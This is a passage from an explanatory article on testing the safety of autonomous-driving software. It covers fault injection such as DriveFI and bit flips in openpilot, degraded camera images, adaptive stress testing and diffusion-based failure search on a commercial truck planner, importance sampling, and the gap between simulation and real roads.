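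To find the rare moments when a single wrong value is enough, Jha and colleagues used a margin

δ = *d*(safe) − *d*(stop),

where *d*(safe) is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and *d*(stop) is the distance it needs to stop. In one example, a car on a freeway is accelerating when another vehicle changes into its lane, and δ falls from 20 metres to 2. If a fault then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, the car can no longer stop in time. The same fault a few seconds earlier would probably have done no harm.

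DriveFI searches for such moments with a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how each variable in the driving software depends on the others. For each camera frame of a normal run, the model predicts how the car would move if one variable took a wrong value. DriveFI then runs the full simulation only for faults predicted to turn a positive δ into zero or less.

Each Apollo scenario had 2,400 frames and 41 types of fault, or 98,400 candidate faults. Simulating them all would have taken 615 days. Over three scenarios, DriveFI selected 561 faults in under four hours, and simulating those took another 54 hours. Of the 561, 460 (82%) led to a hazard, usually a collision with a pedestrian, while random single faults in Apollo's variables had caused no hazards. All 460 occurred in 68 of the 7,200 frames. Many of these frames showed the moment when the software first registered a pedestrian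 or when the car began to brake.

The 82% measures how well DriveFI selects faults, not how likely a fault is to cause a crash. DriveFI selected only about one in 500 of the candidate faults. Each selected fault set a variable directly to an extreme or wrong value, which a real hardware fault might rarely do.

### Faults in recent driving models

Selected faults are also far more dangerous than random ones in learned driving models. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system whose neural network plans the car's path. They flipped two bits in the network's stored weights because ordinary error-correcting memory cannot repair a double flip. The network reuses its weights for every image, so the error persists from frame to frame.

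Zhao and colleagues narrowed down more than 53 billion possible double flips by finding the 100 most influential weights, then the bits in those weights that pushed the planned path furthest off course. They also used STPA, the method described earlier for finding unsafe commands, to write rules for vulnerable moments when they should inject the fault. For example, acceleration is dangerous when the car is closing on the vehicle ahead and the gap is below about 2.5 seconds.

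| Bits | Moment | Following too closely | Leaving the lane | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Selected | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Selected | Vulnerable | 42% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

The choice of bits mattered much more than the timing. When both were chosen, accidents happened about five seconds after the fault on average. A newer openpilot version with a redesigned network was also vulnerable. It had forward collisions in 27.5% of runs in a smaller test with faults chosen to make the car accelerate.

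The random row is the better guide to accidental faults, and its results hardly differ from those of driving with no fault. The dangerous flips were mostly in exponent and sign bits, and Tung and colleagues found that exponent bits were the least likely to flip when a circuit was defective. The selected rows are more relevant to sabotage, because an attacker who can change memory would choose which bits to flip.

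Degraded camera images are a much more ordinary fault. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added noise, fog and lighting changes to 1,996 recorded scenes and gave them to Alpamayo R1, a model with 10 billion parameters that writes a short explanation for each path it plans. With clear images, its paths were on average 2.00 metres from the human driver's. Simulated dense fog increased this distance to only 2.09 metres, and the most severe noise increased it to 2.30 metres.

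The average error changed little, even though individual plans changed a lot, because a path that moves from two metres left of the human's to two metres right has the same error as before. In dense fog, 47% of the plans shifted by more than Priyadershi and Frtunikj's threshold of 5 metres. Their formula adds the squared shifts at all 64 points of the path and takes the square root, so a shift of about 0.6 metres at every point is enough to reach the threshold, and that could still matter next to a cyclist.

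The path shifted 5.3 times as much on average when the explanation changed as when it stayed the same. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest using such changes as a warning signal. But a car in fog has no clear image of the same scene to compare against, so a monitor would need some other reference. The test also used recordings, so it does not show whether the car would have corrected itself a moment later.

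### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses reinforcement learning to find failures. The learning program does not drive the car. It controls small disturbances in the simulation, such as errors in the measured position of another vehicle, and tries to cause a crash with the most plausible disturbances it can find. Its total reward for a run is

Σₜ log *p*(*a*ₜ) − penalty,

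where *p*(*a*ₜ) is the probability of the disturbance at step *t*. The penalty is zero if there is a collision. Otherwise it is a fixed amount plus an amount that grows with the closest distance between the vehicles, so a near miss scores better than a wide one. Without the penalty, the program would learn to cause no disturbance at all.

Because of the logarithm, the program tends to choose modest errors over extreme ones. If errors follow a bell curve, an error of three standard deviations lowers the reward by 4.5, while six errors of one standard deviation lower it by 3 in total. If either would cause a crash, the program learns to use the six smaller errors.

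Earlier tests of such methods mostly used simple academic planners. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied them to software from Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company that supported the study and whose staff took part. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway, and noise shifts where the truck perceives it to be. At a distance of 50 metres, the noise along the road has a standard deviation of 2 metres. Torc's planner chooses paths using a hierarchy of rules, so the study does not show how a learned planner would perform.

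Warner and colleagues compared AST with ordinary random noise and with diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS). DiFS trains a generative model to produce noise sequences, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains the model on those, and repeats.

| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2,000 | 0% | – |
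| AST | 300 | 94.6% | $0.023 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | $0.518 |

The costs cover only cloud computing for the test runs. At the same hourly price, training cost about $11 for AST and $16 for DiFS, and the 2,000 random runs, which found no collisions, cost about $31. A simple standard planner crashed in 40.1% of random runs, so results for academic planners are a poor guide to commercial ones.

AST's high collision rate is less impressive than it looks, because it relied on very improbable noise. The average log-probability of its failures was −2,870, compared with −1,491 for DiFS. The difference in probability is hundreds of orders of magnitude, although the figures also depend on run length. The DiFS failures used noise about as likely as that in an ordinary run, but random testing still missed them because very few sequences of that kind lead to a crash.

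Of the nine DiFS collisions, Warner and colleagues attributed five to the planner. In the other four, the truck would have needed to brake harder than it could to avoid the collision. Another ten runs were near misses, in which the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds.

Warner and colleagues looked for common patterns in 300 AST failures using principal component analysis, which describes each noise sequence as a mixture of a few typical ones. The failures fell into three clusters. The sideways errors followed much the same pattern throughout, while errors along the road varied more. When they replayed a typical noise sequence from each cluster, the truck crashed in every scenario they tried.

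They also moved the cut-in 5 metres closer or further away and ran the trained AST program 100 times in each altered scenario. All 200 runs ended in a collision, so the weakness does not depend on one exact position, although these were still highway cut-ins very similar to the original. Part of the error pattern in each cluster is unrelated to why the truck crashed, because a collision required position errors to the left, but AST often added unnecessary errors to the right first.

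### From a search to a probability

A search that makes 94.6% of runs fail doesn't show how often the truck would fail in normal use. Importance sampling can provide an estimate by giving each failure a weight that corrects for how much the search favoured it. For *N* runs with disturbances *x*ᵢ,

P(failure) ≈ (1/*N*) Σ *F*ᵢ × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ).

*F*ᵢ is 1 if run *i* fails and 0 otherwise. The disturbance has probability density *p* in normal use and *q* in the search.

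Suppose a truck crashes whenever it perceives another vehicle more than 4 metres too far away, and its errors follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 metre. The true probability of a crash is about 3.2 in 100,000. If the search draws errors from a bell curve centred on 4 metres instead, about half the runs fail, and the weight *p*/*q* works out as e^(8 − 4*x*). Five runs might look like this:

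| Error *x* (metres) | Crash | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | No | 0 |
| 3.6 | No | 0 |
| 4.2 | Yes | 0.000151 |
| 4.5 | Yes | 0.000045 |
| 5.3 | Yes | 0.000002 |

The contributions add up to 0.000198. Dividing by five gives about 4 in 100,000, even though three of the five runs crashed. With 1,000 runs, the estimate would typically be within about 7% of the true value. Ordinary random testing would need about 7 million runs to be as precise.

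The method's estimate can be far too low if the search overlooks a type of failure. Suppose the truck also crashes when it perceives the vehicle as more than 4 metres closer than it is, perhaps because it brakes sharply and a lorry hits it from behind. The true probability of a crash doubles to 6.3 in 100,000. But the search almost never samples such errors, so the estimate stays at 3.2 in 100,000, and nothing in the results shows that it is too low.

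AST is prone to this problem because it can settle on a single pattern of failure. Warner and colleagues report collision rates for their searches, not an estimated probability of a crash in service. They also chose their noise model to represent the most noise a sensor should be allowed to produce, so a probability calculated from it would not reflect how a particular truck's sensors behave.

### The gap between simulation and road

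Simulated cameras may show glare or dust inaccurately, and simulated drivers may brake or give way when real ones would not. A simulation may therefore produce failures that would never happen on the road and miss others that would.

Simulation also differs from real driving in timing, because a simulator can wait for the driving software to finish its calculations. Hardware-in-the-loop testing addresses this by running the software on the kind of small computer a vehicle would carry, connected to a simulated world. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports tests of this kind in which cameras delivered ten frames a second and some frames were lost. Raising the share of lost frames from 1% to 10% reduced a modular system's success rate from 97% to 55% when overtaking, but only from 99.6% to 94% when following another vehicle. The success rate of PilotNet, a simple end-to-end network, fell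 from 98% to 85% on sharp bends. Bit flips did more damage in the control software than in perception, because later stages had less chance to correct the error.

Yuan and Kurdahi also trained a language model to write such tests. They estimate that it cuts preparation for each type of fault from 12 hours to 10 minutes. The driving tasks ranked in broadly the same order in its tests as in the hand-written ones, but with 10% of frames lost, the success rate for overtaking was 62% in its tests and 55% in the hand-written ones. Both sets of tests were simulated, so the comparison is not evidence about real roads.

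Simulators that reconstruct scenes from real recordings reduce the difference in appearance between simulation and reality. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) used 24 reconstructed scenes to test driving models that reason in words. When a stationary vehicle was added, frontal collisions rose from about one run in four to about four in five. Of 18 scenes that the model had driven without a collision, 13 ended in a collision once the vehicle was added. Because an added vehicle might look artificial, the paper also describes a stricter test, in which a vehicle already in the recording either stops or keeps driving and nothing else in the scene changes.

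The most direct check is to compare simulated failures with real ones. Jha and colleagues point out that DriveFI can recreate situations like a fatal Tesla crash, in which the car accelerated after the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed another vehicle. This resemblance makes the simulated failures more believable, but one crash is not enough to validate the simulator. Warner and colleagues did not examine the gap between simulation and reality, and Zhao and colleagues left tests on real vehicles to future work.

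A thorough check of the simulator would have to measure both false alarms and missed failures. Engineers could stage a sample of simulated failures on a test track with dummy vehicles to see how many also occur there. They could also recreate recorded crashes and near misses in the simulator to see how many it reproduces.

### What a search leaves out

Finding many failures does not show that few remain. The 300 AST failures that Warner and colleagues analysed formed only three clusters, and more runs of the same search might only add to those. Comparing two different searches can give a rough estimate of how many kinds of failure both missed. If one finds 20 kinds, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15/10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. This assumes that the searches find failures independently. In practice, both tend to find the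 failures that are easiest to find, which makes the estimate too low.

The results of a search also depend on how it defines failure. Warner and colleagues counted only collisions with the nearby vehicle. In DriveFI, Jha and colleagues defined a hazard as coming within a metre of an obstacle ahead or leaving the lane. They deliberately left out traffic rules because these vary from place to place. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) counted a run as successful if the car reached its destination in time, which a car could do even after scraping a parked vehicle.

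Success rates alone can miss dangerous behaviour. Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, found that black and frozen camera images could reduce the success of object-handling robots to similarly low levels but caused different dangers. Frozen images led to more extreme joint movements, while black images could make a robot drop more of the objects it was holding. In trials with real robots, some runs that counted as successes still involved unintended contact.

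Engineers could look for faults like the one behind Waymo's school-bus recall by defining failure as moving past a stopped bus while its signals are active, even without a collision. They could then reward the search algorithm for finding small prediction errors that make the car do this.
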